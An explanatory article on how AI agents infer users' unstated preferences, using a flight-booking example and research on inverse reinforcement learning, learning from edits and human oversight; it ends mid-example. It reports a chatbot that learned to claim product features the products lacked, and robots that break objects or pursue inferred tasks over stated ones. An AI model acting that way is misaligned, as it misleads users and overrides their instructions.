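# Keeping humans in the loop by design: how AI agents can act on preferences people have not stated

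## What it means to act on unstated preferences

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying things, writing files or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. Its user, the person it acts for, tells it what they want but leaves a lot out, partly because some things seem too obvious to mention and partly because nobody can list everything they care about before buying a plane ticket. The agent has to fill these gaps. Researchers study how it can do so well while people keep the power to correct and stop it, drawing on economics, machine learning and older work on how people supervise automatic machinery.

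In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) report an experiment comparing written instructions with past choices as guides for an agent. They give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. Suppose the agent finds two non-refundable fares. Fare A costs $1,200 and has a 20-hour layover, while fare B costs $1,350 and has a 3-hour layover. A user who cares only about price prefers A, which is $150 cheaper. A user who would pay $20 to avoid each hour of layover prefers B by $190, because the layover is as bad as another $400 on A and another $60 on B, which brings the totals to $1,600 and $1,410.

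Both users type "buy the cheapest", so the agent cannot tell from those words which user it is working for. The second user is not unusual, because ticket B is better for anyone who would pay more than about $8.80 to avoid an hour of layover.

An agent that takes the words literally buys option A. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a philosopher's survey of what an AI system might aim to follow, treats obedience to instructions as the simplest candidate. It warns against this approach with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish.

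The user's stated preference is a low price, because that is what they have told the agent they want. A revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. If the user paid extra for the quicker connection on each of their last four trips, those purchases suggest, but don't prove, that they dislike layovers. Someone who always bought the cheapest ticket as a student may not have been able to afford any other. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that circumstances can keep people from acting on what they value.

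A latent preference is an unstated user preference that is relevant to the agent's choice. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt to their users, divides preferences into explicit ones and implicit ones, which the agent infers from behaviour or context. "Latent" is broader than "implicit" because it also covers preferences that the user's past behaviour does not reveal.

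### Putting numbers on the gap

A reward function gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the user. For the flight, a simple one is minus the price, minus the hours of layover multiplied by what avoiding each hour is worth to this user. That hourly figure is $0 for the price-only user and $20 for the layover-averse one. The agent knows the fares and the timetable but not the hourly figure. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) similarly models a user's utility as a sum of rewards over time, with rewards that depend on preferences the AI does not know at the start. Putting money and tiredness on one scale is a simplification. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes both that a single number can always represent what people value and that their preferences stay fixed.

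The agent's belief is the probabilities it gives to the different things the user might want. Here it might give a 50% chance that the user minds layovers.

Regret is how much less value an action yields than the best available action. The table shows the reward and regret of each fare for each user.

| User | Agent buys A | Agent buys B |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about price | −$1,200 (regret $0) | −$1,350 (regret $150) |
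| Would pay $20 to avoid each hour | −$1,600 (regret $190) | −$1,410 (regret $0) |

With even odds, buying A has an expected regret of $95 (half of $190) and buying B has one of $75 (half of $150), so B is the better guess. B remains better as long as the chance that the user minds layovers is above about 44%.

That last figure should worry a designer. An agent that puts the chance at 45% thinks the user probably does care only about price, yet by this calculation it should still spend an extra $150 of the user's money, against the plain words of the instruction, because wrongly choosing A costs more. The calculation leaves out how people feel about an assistant that overrules them on a hunch, and the option of finding out more before paying. That option matters because, at even odds, no guess gets the expected loss below $75.

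Regret in this sense is a quantity, not necessarily a feeling. A user who dislikes layovers but flies on A, never learning that B existed, has lost $190 and may feel nothing.

### Known, recognised on sight, or not yet formed

The arithmetic assumes that the user already has an hourly figure in mind. Sometimes they do, as when a user knows they hate long layovers but didn't think to say so. The agent can then find out by asking.

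In other cases, the user would recognise the preference only when they saw the result. They might express no opinion about layovers when asked, but immediately reject an itinerary with a layover from six in the morning until two the next morning.

Sometimes the user has no preference yet. Suppose fare A is two separate tickets, so the second airline owes the traveller nothing if the first flight runs late. A user who has never heard of this arrangement has no view on it and can't usefully answer a question about it until someone explains what it means.

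Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, make much the same distinctions using terms from information economics. People can say what they want in a "search" feature, such as price, when asked. They need examples before they can judge an "experience" feature, and some technical knowledge before they can judge a "credence" feature. To test these categories, they had 25 participants imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent and asked each about ten features. Participants could answer directly, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. No participant answered all ten directly, and for 44%, the ten features included all three kinds. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same class for everyone, so an agent cannot use a fixed list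 of which features to ask about and which to show.

The study is small, and it counted any written answer as a preference, though participants might have chosen differently in a shop.

Agents have more trouble with unformed preferences. *ACCORD* (2026), a test of how well agents work with users in shopping and travel planning, gives the example of a traveller who forgets to mention dates, and who realises that they need checked luggage only when the agent brings up a fare that includes it. The strongest of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, scored 0.80 out of 1 in shopping on firm preferences that users held from the start but had not mentioned, and 0.23 on those that arise only when the agent brings up the right detail. In travel the scores were 0.88 and 0.65. The users in this test were language models with every preference written into their scripts, including the ones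 they were supposed not to have formed, which makes scoring possible. A real traveller who has not formed a view on separate tickets has no preference for the agent's choice to match.

### Three tests of fit, and where they part

There are at least three ways to test whether a ticket the agent bought fitted the user's latent preferences. One is whether the user would have chosen it if the agent had shown them both fares before paying. Another is whether the user endorses the purchase after the trip. A third is whether the user would endorse it if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned soundly, which is close to what Gabriel calls aligning with informed preferences.

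If a user hates layovers and knows it, B is the right choice by every test. Another user might choose A because the $150 saving is on the screen and the extra 17 hours are weeks away, then wish they had B after a night on an airport bench. They would have chosen A, but they do not endorse that choice. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on recommender systems, points to the same pattern in television, where many people report watching more than they endorse in retrospect. It suggests showing people a summary of their past month and asking how happy they are with it.

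The quality of a choice made on the spot also depends on what the agent has told the user. Liang and colleagues tested this with 200 people who shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each had an assigned requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. One chatbot was trained on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation. People who used it rated it 3.74 out of 5 right after talking to it, but 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The other chatbot was trained on ratings that simulated customers gave after seeing how things turned out, and its scores barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. The "regret rate", or how often people returned what they had bought, was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. Because the requirements were assigned, the experiment provides little evidence about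 people changing their minds. It does show that users can approve of an agent in the moment even though it has misled them, because training on immediate ratings had taught the first chatbot to claim features that the products lacked.

Hindsight can also mislead. Suppose the agent buys B, the first flight runs four hours late, and the user misses the 3-hour connection. They may well wish they had A, whose long gap would have absorbed the delay. If such delays are rare, B was still the right purchase given what anyone could have known. The better-informed test therefore depends on what the informed person is assumed to know. Someone who knew this flight would be late would take A. But an agent can know only the odds of a delay, which favor B, so the odds are the fairer standard.

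Other users would choose A, fly on it and call the trip fine, because they have never flown any other way and assume that comfort is for other people. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, calls such preferences adaptive, because people with few opportunities learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists adaptive preferences, along with underspecified, misinformed and harmful ones, among the reasons why revealed preferences are not enough. For these users, A passes the tests of choice beforehand and verdict afterwards, and fails only the better-informed test.

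It is hard to rely on the judgment of a better-informed version of the user, because nobody can consult that person. Gabriel points out that this approach has to filter the preferences people actually show, so it no longer rests on observation alone, and that a rational and well-informed person can still want harmful things. An agent free to apply the filter as it saw fit could buy B for the price-only user on the theory that they would agree if they understood sleep better.

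The user's own choice between the two fares is the only one of these tests that the agent can run before paying, which matters because the ticket is non-refundable. What a better-informed user would choose is more useful as a guide to what the agent should show the user, such as the length of the layover or the rule on missed connections, than as a reason to overrule them. Verdicts after the trip come too late for this purchase, but over many trips they would show whether the agent had been describing the options honestly.

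### Where the person stands

Showing someone the fares only helps if they can still affect the purchase. Writers on agents usually place people in, on or out of "the loop", the cycle in which the agent acts and checks the result. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) defines the three positions this way: a person in the loop approves every consequential action before it runs, a person on the loop monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person out of the loop gives only occasional guidance while the agent acts alone. The paper examined a public collection of such loops for coding agents and found human approval in 36% of them, concentrated where actions were destructive or financial, or reached live or outside systems. Buying a non-refundable ticket is a similar kind of action.

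*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the distinction between humans "in the loop" and "on the loop" with the causal question of what happens if the person does nothing. A person is a gate if the process needs their approval, and a switch if they can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. Suppose the agent sends a message proposing fare A at midnight, while the layover-averse user is asleep. If the agent must wait for a yes, the user has no ticket in the morning, and fares A and B may both be gone because prices change. If the message gives the user thirty minutes to object, they wake up with a ticket that is $190 worse for them than fare B.

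A user who sees only results gets the receipt after the agent has bought the ticket. Baum and Laux count periodic review after the fact as a delayed form of being on the loop, and its corrections affect only later decisions. The user can tell the agent to avoid long layovers next time, but it is too late to change this ticket. The cases differ in whether the person can act before the purchase takes effect, however long that takes. If the ticket were refundable, reading the receipt the next day might be soon enough.

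Keeping people in control "by design" means building the system so that users have a chance to object. An agent making a purchase, for example, pauses before paying, shows what it is about to do, lets the user refuse, and keeps a way to stop or undo the action. If it goes straight from search results to payment, even the most attentive user has no chance to step in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It treats autonomy as a choice separate from capability, so the same model with the same tools could run at any of the paper's five levels, which are named for the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. The next three roles are collaborator, consultant and approver, and the last is observer, who can only read the logs and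 press an emergency off-switch.

The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on providers of high-risk systems, who must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*). This includes being able to override or reverse an output and bring the system to a safe halt. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An agent that buys holiday flights probably falls outside that list.

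Pausing for approval does not by itself give the user control. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable, and that the person must be able to see for themselves what is happening in the loop. An approval prompt might read "Melbourne to Washington, $1,200. Buy?" The user who dislikes layovers asked for a cheap flight and sees one, so they press yes. The agent got permission, but the user still has the wrong ticket. A prompt that also listed fare B and gave both layovers would have saved them $190.

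## Inferring preferences from choices and corrections

A user's past flight bookings can give an agent evidence of how they feel about layovers, which the instruction "buy the cheapest" doesn't provide. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for using such evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and a program finds, by trial and error, behaviour that scores well on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program is given the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

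An early paper on the problem, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes that the observed behaviour is the best possible. It works out which reward functions would make that behaviour the best, and gives three algorithms for finding one. Many reward functions always fit, including one that gives every outcome zero, which fits because every behaviour then earns the same reward.

The agent may not need to find the right reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a program can learn from an expert to perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. In the flight example, the agent likewise doesn't have to know whether avoiding an hour of layover is worth $15 or $30 to the user, since fare B is the better ticket for anyone who values it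 above about $8.80.

Suppose the user once paid $700 for a flight with a 2-hour layover when one with a 12-hour layover cost $600. If people always picked what was best for them, paying $100 to avoid ten hours would mean that avoiding an hour was worth at least $10 to the user, and the agent should buy B. But people sometimes misread timetables or click on the first result. If the same user saved $100 on another trip by accepting ten extra hours, an agent that treated every choice as deliberate could explain both purchases only if avoiding an hour was worth exactly $10 to the user.

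### A formula for imperfect choices

The agent therefore needs a human model that allows for mistakes. The usual one makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(beta × reward), where exp is the exponential function and beta is a number that says how reliably the person picks what is better for them. With two options, this becomes:

P(choose X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (reward of X − reward of Y)))

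*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which uses the formula, calls beta the "rationality parameter". When beta is zero, the person chooses at random. As beta grows, they pick the better option more often, and big mistakes become rarer than small ones.

This example uses a beta of 0.01 per dollar. For the user who would pay $20 to avoid each hour, the quicker flight cost $740 in all ($700 plus two hours at $20) and the slower one $840. The quicker flight was $100 better, so the formula gives a 73% chance that this user would choose it. For the user who cares only about price, the quicker flight was $100 worse, so the chance is 27%.

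Bayes' rule turns these figures into a new belief. The agent multiplies its prior belief in each kind of user by the chance that such a user would have made the choice, then rescales so that the results add up to one. With even prior odds:

(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

After one past choice, the agent's belief that the user minds layovers rises from 0.50 to 0.73. A second choice of the same kind raises it to 0.88. B was already the agent's best guess, but the expected regret of buying it falls from $75 to about $40 after the first choice and $18 after the second.

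These numbers depend heavily on beta, as the table shows.

| Beta (per dollar) | Belief after one such choice | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |

The agent has to assume a beta or estimate one from other choices. If it sets beta too high, it becomes nearly certain about what the user wants after one careless click, while too low a beta means it learns almost nothing from years of bookings. Observing more choices can't fully solve this problem, because different preferences combined with different kinds of mistake can produce the same behaviour.

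The calculation also treats each purchase as an independent decision. Four choices like the first would raise the belief to 0.98, but if an employer's booking site hid the cheaper flights every time, four purchases would be hardly better evidence than one. And the calculation assumes that the user was only trying to buy a ticket, but someone who knows an agent is watching may choose partly to teach it.

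### Choices against written instructions

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, 267 adults in the United States first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. A lottery is a list of sums of money with the chance of winning each. Some pairs had an obviously better option and some were close. Others tested for well-known ways people depart from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of consistent choice under risk.

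Each subject then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and could look back at their 13 choices while writing. They then made 13 new, similar choices. For each subject, the researchers gave one Claude Opus 4.5 agent the earlier choices and another the instructions. Subjects had a reason to take both the earlier choices and the instructions seriously, because their bonus could come from a lottery that either agent picked.

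The agent given a person's earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of their later ones, compared with 71% for the agent given the prompt and 65% for an agent given no information about the person. Out of 13 questions, that is about 9.6, 9.2 and 8.5 correct predictions. The difference between using choices and using prompts is statistically significant, but it is less than half a question per person.

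The more useful finding for a designer may be that the agent needed little choice data. Two choices from the close pairs, or from the pairs that tested for departures from the theory, were enough to match a whole written prompt. Two choices from the obvious pairs got the agent only to 68%. One would expect this from the exponential formula, because when nearly everyone picks the same option, seeing someone pick it hardly changes the agent's belief about them.

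Ellis and Huang also fitted a version of that short formula to each subject's first 13 choices, with a reward function that allowed for dislike of risk. The choices were simple, and the formula predicted 75% of the later ones. This was statistically indistinguishable from the 74% predicted by the language model, one of the strongest of its day.

The prompts did worse mainly because of how people wrote them. When the researchers had Claude write a prompt from each subject's 13 choices, an agent using that prompt scored 73%. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. Subjects whose choices departed more often from expected utility theory were harder to predict by either method, but accuracy fell more with the prompts, perhaps because such preferences take more words to describe.

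Individual results varied a lot around the averages. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, prompts for 28%, and the rest tied. Subjects could not tell which worked better for them. When asked to pick the agent that would act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is statistically no better than chance. So a settings page that lets users choose between "follow my instructions" and "learn from my history" would probably not help much.

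An agent will often have both a written prompt and a record of the user's past choices, and they may conflict, as "buy the cheapest" conflicts with a history of paying for short layovers. Ellis and Huang took the cases where the two agents disagreed and gave a third agent both kinds of information. It followed the written prompt 67% of the time when running on Claude and 49% of the time on GPT-5.4. The ticket a user gets could therefore depend on which model the agent runs on.

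These findings may not all carry over to flights. Lotteries suit the experiment because everything that matters is on the screen and the researchers know which option each subject turned down. A purchase history contains much less information. A receipt for $700 doesn't show the $600 alternative, and if every other flight that day had cost more, the same receipt would be little evidence about layovers. The later lotteries also closely resembled the earlier ones, so the experiment doesn't test whether choices in one area of life predict choices in another.

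There is reason to expect instructions to do better in travel, because few people have practice describing their attitude to risk, while anyone can write "no layovers over six hours". The scoring also somewhat favours choice data, because a prediction counted as right when it matched the subject's later choice. Matching choices is a doubtful goal when people choose one thing and endorse another. Ellis and Huang give present bias, the pull of immediate rewards, as an example. The three-point gap could easily shrink or reverse elsewhere. The finding that a couple of well-chosen examples can be worth as much as a paragraph of instructions seems more likely to hold up.

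### Learning from edits

Users also give evidence of their preferences when they change something the agent has done. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) fits such corrections into the exponential formula by specifying what the person was choosing among. Someone comparing two outcomes is choosing between those two, someone demonstrating a task is choosing from everything they could have done, and someone correcting a robot is choosing among changes to what it was already doing.

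Suppose the agent drafts a booking for fare A, and the user swaps in a $1,300 flight with a 7-hour layover that appeared just below it. If the agent treats the swap as a demonstration, it will conclude that this flight beats every other, including B, whereas if it treats the swap as a comparison, it will conclude only that the flight beats A. The second reading is safer because a user who would pay $20 to avoid each hour is $30 better off with B than with the flight they swapped in, and may not have scrolled down to B. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* likewise treats a correction as a local comparison with what the agent did.

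People often correct a writing assistant's draft before they send it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIPHER, a method that turns these edits into descriptions of what the user likes. When the user changes a draft substantially, a language model writes a short description that would explain the change, such as "bullet points", and CIPHER stores it with a record of the document. For the next document, CIPHER looks up the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the instructions. The model doesn't need retraining, and the user can read and change the descriptions.

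Across 200 documents, CIPHER cut the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. GPT-4 played the user, editing to fit preferences hidden from the agent. In a small check, three people edited summaries to fit preferences the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of summaries from an agent that had the true preference from the start.

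Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, object that when a user edits an agent's draft, the draft shapes the result, which may not be what the user would have written. Their method, PROSE, learns from texts the user wrote without help. The agent attempts the same piece of writing, compares its version with the user's, revises its description of the user's style and tries again. It then splits the description into parts and drops any that the user's other texts don't support. PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER, again with a language model playing the user. The drawback is that somebody has to write those texts from scratch, which is the work people hoped to hand over.

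Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared ways of retraining a model on users' edits. One way treats the edited text as a target to copy. Another uses the edit as a comparison, treating the edited text only as better than the draft. They trained on edits from two kinds of simulated user, a thorough one who fixed everything and a lazier one who fixed only some things each time, and then tested every model on the thorough user.

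For summaries, the untrained model needed about 0.95 edits per word. Training it to copy the thorough user's edits lowered this to 0.54, but copying the lazier user's edits lowered it only to 0.93, because the model learned to produce half-corrected text. Treating edits as comparisons worked better for the lazier user, at 0.83, but with thorough edits it did worse than no training, at 1.08. Training on edits both as text to copy and as comparisons lowered the figure to 0.21 with thorough edits and 0.36 with lazy ones, although for emails this combination was not reliably the best.

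Real users seem closer to the lazy kind. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested simplified edit-learning methods first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. With the simulated user, two methods beat the no-learning baseline after a single edit. With people, the method that showed the model past edits as examples brought no significant improvement. The method that kept a running list of preferences did improve, but its eight participants had mostly deleted sentences, and Gröner and Chiou did not trust the result.

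In one example of how the learning failed, the model correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record how long the summary had been or what the user had cut, so the next summary was no shorter. Simulated users also left longer texts for the children's audience, averaging 157 tokens (word fragments) against 88 for human users. Their style was more extreme and more consistent, which made it easier to learn.

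This experiment casts doubt on the size of the gains in the other studies, nearly all of which come from language models editing other language models' work. It can't show that learning from edits fails in general, because the analysis included only 30 of the 76 people recruited and the methods lacked CIPHER's lookup of similar documents.

### Turning a conversation into rules

An agent can also learn a user's preferences in a short conversation and keep them. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, present CLIPR, a method that does this using plain-language rules.

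CLIPR starts with a few example tasks, each with several acceptable actions and no indication of which the user prefers. For a household robot, one might be "bring me a drink", with iced tea, hot coffee and cola available. A language model looks for differences between the options, such as temperature, where the user's preference is still unclear, and asks about one of them. It repeats this until it judges the answers sufficient or reaches a limit on questions. Then it writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold", which it uses to make later decisions. For the travel agent, a rule might be "Avoid layovers over six hours if the extra cost is under $200".

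The first list of rules may be wrong, so CLIPR also tracks how often its decisions match what the user wanted. If accuracy drops well below its past average, the model assesses whether the rules caused the drop, and may ask the user another question and propose a change. CLIPR adopts the change only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on recent decisions whose right answers are known. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, 8 of 33 proposed changes passed this check.

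The researchers tested CLIPR on three sets of household tasks. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the user's preferences, averaged over four language models.

| Method | Kitchen requests | Tidying objects away | Fetching items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference information | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
| Examples with the right answers | 82.8 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| Conversation kept as a transcript (GATE) | 64.0 | 33.8 | 60.3 |
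| CIPHER (better version) | 72.8 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| CLIPR | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |

The comparison with GATE is the most interesting because GATE also questions the user but gives the model the raw transcript instead of rules. CLIPR did better, which suggests that writing the rules down helps, though CLIPR also had the advantage of learning how its decisions turned out. CLIPR made up to 96% fewer calls to the language model than CIPHER, which continually revisits its descriptions. Rules that one language model wrote often worked for another, so a user who changed provider might be able to keep their rules.

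In a study with 30 people, CLIPR got 84% of familiar kitchen decisions right, compared with 70% for GATE and 61% for CIPHER. On new kinds of task, CLIPR scored 87%, GATE 85% and CIPHER 81%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was not statistically significant. Of the participants, 97% agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately. Participants also found CLIPR less effort to use.

CLIPR assumes that a user's preferences are stable. Its three large tests used invented preference profiles, so they show that it can recover a consistent set of preferences but not that real people have one. CLIPR also needs the user to accept or correct every decision, which the large tests simulated by looking up the answer. People may tolerate this for drinks and snacks, but a correction cannot undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket.

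### Right preference, wrong setting

An agent that easily carries a rule over to new tasks can also apply it where it doesn't belong. The simulated user in Gao and colleagues' experiment wanted encyclopedia articles summarized as bullet points, film reviews as questions and answers, and news as playful stories. When the agent learned a single preference from all the edits together, the user had to edit the summaries 20% to 35% more than if the agent had learned nothing. For emails, the same method reduced editing by 14% to 21%, so learning one preference for everything can look harmless until the user's wishes vary enough.

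Retraining doesn't remove the problem. Misra and colleagues show one of their better models summarising an article about drug development as questions and answers, a style the user liked for other documents, when the user wanted an inquisitive summary with emojis. For another document the user wanted questions and answers, but the model wrote ordinary prose.

The flight purchases could mislead an agent in the same way. Suppose the user's employer paid for the $700 ticket, but the trip to Washington is a holiday that the user is paying for. A user who would pay only $5 of their own money to avoid an hour of layover still has good reason to take the quicker flight when the company is paying. An agent that learned "prefers short layovers" from that purchase would be right about the user but buy the wrong ticket for the holiday, because at $5 an hour, fare A is $65 better than fare B.

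One precaution is to record what the user did and the circumstances, and to put off deciding what it means. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an agent that drafts plans and emails for contacting people. Its instructions tell a language model to note what the user added or removed and at what stage of the work, and not to infer motives. In one sample entry, the user removed two people from a contact list and kept others, two of whom are faculty members. The user might prefer faculty, or might know that the two people removed are away, and the entry leaves both possibilities open.

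The agent has to decide which past cases resemble the present one. CIPHER does this by comparing the text of documents, and the preference it inferred for a summary was closest to the right one about half the time, compared with one time in five for guessing. Two bookings from Melbourne to Washington look almost identical as text, even if the company paid for the first and the user is paying for the second. An agent that records the route, fare and layover cannot tell them apart unless it also records who paid.

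## Reading an instruction as evidence of what the user wants

An agent told to "buy the cheapest" can treat the instruction as its goal and buy fare A, which costs least, whatever else it learns about the user. Or it can treat the instruction as something the user did, like their past bookings, and infer which preferences would have led them to type it. The instruction is usually the best single piece of evidence, but the agent can weigh it against others. If the user's calendar shows a meeting in Washington three hours before the fare A flight lands, an agent that reads the instruction as evidence has reason to doubt that the user wants A.

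### What the designer had in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies a version of this idea to people who write reward functions for robots. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects the robot to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that works well in tests on those surfaces. Alice never thought about lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value. When the robot meets lava, it may drive straight in if it treats the function as its goal.

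The robot can instead treat the function as a clue to what Alice wants, written by someone who was picturing grass and dirt. For this it needs a human model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a function the better it would make the robot behave, by her own true standards, in the setting she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward, setting) ∝ exp(beta × true reward that a robot following the stated reward would earn in that setting)

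The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the exponential formula for imperfect choices again, with beta now measuring how good Alice is at writing reward functions. As with past bookings, Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about what Alice really wants:

P(true reward | stated reward, setting) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward, setting) × P(true reward)

From this calculation, the robot learns a good deal about how Alice ranks grass and dirt, but nothing about lava. The test ground had no lava, so a function that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same driving there. Alice's choice between them is therefore no evidence of what she wants the robot to do about lava.

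An agent could read "buy the cheapest" in the same way. Suppose the user could have typed either that or "buy the cheapest without a long layover". If they were picturing fares that all had the same layover, both instructions would lead to the same purchase, so the agent learns nothing about layovers from which one they typed. But if they were picturing fares like A and B, a user who minds layovers had good reason to mention them. The table uses the earlier beta of 0.01 per dollar and even prior odds.

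| Fares the user was picturing | Chance that a price-only user types "buy the cheapest" | Chance that a layover-averse user types it | Agent's belief that the user minds layovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with the same layover | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Fares like A and B | 82% | 13% | 0.14 |

Fare B is the better guess when the belief is above about 0.44, so the agent should buy B in the first case and A in the second. The same three words can justify buying either ticket, depending on what the user was picturing. The robot in the lava example has this information because engineers know where they tested it, but an agent buying flights has to guess. If it considers the two cases equally likely, its belief is 0.32 and it should buy A. People also leave things out to save typing. The formula ignores this, though it makes their silence weaker evidence.

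Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how listeners interpret ordinary speech. People take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. This inference only works if the speaker has looked at all the apples.

The robot also has to act on its uncertainty about lava. The researchers had it draw a sample of reward functions from its belief and choose the route that did best under the worst of them. A robot that maximised expected reward would treat the average of lava's possible values as certain. On simple maps where 5% of the ground was lava, the researchers' robot reliably went round it. In another version, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other, and the robot headed for a target that registered as one on both. The method also helped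 when the robot had no lava detector, only raw sensor readings. It did worse when Alice's reward function relied on a classifier that had to label every patch of ground as dirt, grass or target.

This caution makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even something good, such as the giant pot of gold in the researchers' example. The method also works only if the robot considers a reward function close to the true one, and it assumes that designers make random mistakes when they often make systematic ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to doing better.

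A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), states the further assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward function. That fits a user who hates layovers and forgot to say so, but not one who has never heard of flights sold as two separate tickets.

### What the surroundings reveal

A person's surroundings can be evidence of preferences they haven't stated. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so she probably does care.

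Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless person would have had an 80% chance of breaking the vase by now, and a careful person a 10% chance. With even prior odds, finding the vase intact raises the robot's belief that Alice cares to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82.

The researchers' algorithm does the same for whole reward functions. For each candidate, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have left the room as the robot finds it, and searches for the function that makes this total largest. The robot then adds the inferred function to the one Alice stated, with a weight the designer has to choose.

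Shah and colleagues tried this in five small simulated worlds, and it worked in four of them. In one, a toy train ran round a track. A robot penalised for any change to its surroundings immediately broke the train to stop its position from changing. The robot that reasoned about Alice left the train alone, because a moving train's position is not evidence of what she wants. In another world, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running. This robot concluded that Alice wanted to keep it running and delivered the remaining battery.

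The method failed with a vase in a part of the room where Alice had no reason to walk. She would have left that vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so finding it intact was no evidence that she did, and the robot broke it on the way to its own destination. As in the lava problem, Alice's past behaviour carries information only about things it could have affected. Oddly, the robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she might have hit the vase.

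The robot's inference also depends on how long it assumes Alice has been there. The longer a vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that she wants it whole. But two apples in a basket after an hour suggest that she wants apples picked, while two apples after a month suggest that she hardly cares.

In the apple world, Alice had set no task, and the robot picked apples because it saw some in her basket. Shah and colleagues were unsure that this is desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it. Inferring what to avoid seems safer than inferring a task, because a robot that wrongly thinks Alice wants apples strips her trees, while wrongly thinking she cares about a vase only makes it take a slightly longer route.

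All five worlds were tiny, and the robot knew exactly how they worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the approach to simulated robots with more complicated movements by working backwards from what the program observes to what must have happened earlier. The method recovered fairly good behaviour from a small number of observed states, but the paper concluded that such evidence cannot completely replace a stated reward.

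For an agent that books flights, the surroundings are files and accounts, such as a calendar that the user keeps clear before 10 a.m. The agent needs more care when inferring preferences from these than from a vase, because default settings and employers' policies shape much of what is in someone's accounts.

### Requirements the user doesn't know about

Alice knows she wants to keep her vase but forgets to mention it. People also give instructions without knowing everything the task requires. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, TiGanEval, to test how agents handle such instructions.

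In the paper's main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries payments. The shop's request logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the reply was lost. An agent that adds the module as asked will charge customers twice, but one that reads the logs first can write a retry that charges each order exactly once.

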